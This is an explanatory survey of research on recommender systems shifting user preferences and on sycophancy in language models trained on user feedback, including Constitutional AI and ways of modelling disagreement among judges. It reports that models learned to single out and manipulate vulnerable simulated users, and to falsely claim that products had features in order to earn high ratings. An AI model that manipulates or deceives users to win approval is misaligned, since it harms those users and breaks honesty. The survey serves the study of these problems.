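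*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences change as they use a recommender. Each user's preferences are a list of numbers u, and the user gets a value of u·x from an item with features x. At each step the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and both the list and the choice affect what the user will like next. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement moved nearly all users' preferences to the same point. A recommender that optimised only for current preferences did the same to a lesser degree.

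Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such effects before launch. They train a model on past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender, then compare the result with a "safe" course of development. One candidate for the safe course is how preferences would change if the feed were random. The distance between the two is the sum, over all the items a user picks, of

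(value under the changed preferences) − (value under the safe preferences)

Suppose that after months of watching political rants, a user gets a value of 0.9 from each one, but would have got only 0.3 if her feed had been random. Every rant she watches then adds 0.6 to the distance. The measure counts engagement that exists only because the feed changed her. On the researchers' evaluation, the recommender trained for long-run engagement did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained to keep the distance small.

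The simulated users follow equations taken from earlier theory, so these percentages don't show how strongly any real feed changes people. A random feed is also an odd standard for natural development. Someone who discovers jazz through good recommendations would count as having moved away from the safe course, and the penalty would make the recommender less likely to make those recommendations.

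Surveys don't solve this problem, because a user's answers change as she does. After a year of rants, the user may say the rants are worth her time and mean it. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues can't represent her case, since it assumes the reflective self's values stay fixed. The platform would have to decide whether to give more authority to the person she was a year ago, the person she is now, or the person she would have become with a different feed.

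In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can affect people's preferences. They find that each definition either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that it rules out useful change. For example, a system judged by someone's original preferences may not help her grow, while one judged by her final preferences can succeed by making her easy to please.

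In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rated manipulative answers highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to interpret than real ones, but a recommender system already personalises every ranking, so it could exploit a small group of people in the same way.

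### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy for ratings given too early is to collect them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tests this idea in several settings, including a chatbot that advises shoppers. If shoppers rate the advice immediately, a model can earn high ratings by falsely claiming that a product has a certain feature. Waiting for every shopper to find out would take too long, so the researchers simulated what would happen after the purchase and collected ratings that took this into account. Models trained on these ratings served people's goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. They also got higher satisfaction ratings from human participants, although their training had used only simulated feedback.

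The method works well when the consequences are easy to see, as when a television lacks the promised feature. It probably works less well for flattering advice about a friendship, because someone who never apologised doesn't see the friendship she could have kept. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had repeated chances to notice any harm from sycophantic advice and still rated the conversations as more helpful. OpenAI's plan after April 2025 to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" has the same limit, because users can stay satisfied without learning whether the advice harmed them.

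A platform could use hindsight without simulation by asking users the next morning about one video from the night before. By then the effects of a late night are obvious, and the user knows what she watched. The platform would still struggle with harms that build up over many videos, since no single video causes them. Simulating the consequences would be less useful here than in shopping, because a viewer at midnight already knows she will be tired tomorrow.

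### Written principles

Another remedy is to rely less on what people approve of in the moment and more on rules they could endorse in advance. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a short list of written principles. The model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. It then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgements replaced human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model. Human comparisons still determined what counted as helpful. People who compared the results found the new model less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and less likely to dodge difficult questions.

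A written rule isn't enough to prevent sycophancy, though. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it when the company released the sycophantic update, but the company had no test that would have caught the breach. Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model trained explicitly to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave higher scores to the answers with more potential to undermine the user's judgement. However, Yu and Rau found clear differences in how strongly ten models from 2026 sided with users in 20 real conflicts. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact ranking may not be reliable, but flattery seems to depend at least partly on developers' choices.

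Feeds could make more use of principles than they have so far. A language model can judge whether a post fits a rule such as "informs more than it provokes", so the platform can score every post, not just the few that users answered surveys about. The experiments that re-ranked X by people's chosen values and YouTube Shorts by their written requests already work roughly this way. When users write the rules, the platform learns what they want from the feed as a whole, which it can't learn from a question about one video. When the company writes them, users' approval no longer counts as evidence that the rules are good, so the company needs another way to justify them, such as the deliberative forum Meta held.

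### Judges who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, as if all judges had the same taste and disagreed only by chance. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average share won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
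| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

If the judges compare each pair equally often, the reward model gives B the highest score, although most judges prefer A to B. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the judges had compared only A and B, without C, A would have scored highest.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this effect in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer. A wide range reveals disagreement that a single number would hide, and a developer can then prefer answers that few people would rate very badly. In their tests, doing so made a model less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract harmful answers. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts how each individual judge would respond and lets the developer choose whose opinions count. When online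 content moderators picked their own juries to judge comments, the verdict changed in 14% of cases.

Platforms already predict each user's answer separately for much of what a feed does, so a cat lover and a football fan don't have to agree. Disagreement matters more when a platform pools answers, for example to choose one set of weights for everyone or to decide whether a post is "good for the world". In those cases, the platform could give more credit to posts that different kinds of people rate well. Facebook did something similar when it looked for sources that drew negative reactions from many different groups.

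Modelling disagreement among judges helps only if some of them see the problem. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic advice more highly and it made them less willing to apologise, regardless of their age, personality or attitude to AI. Any jury chosen from those participants would probably have favoured the flattering reply.
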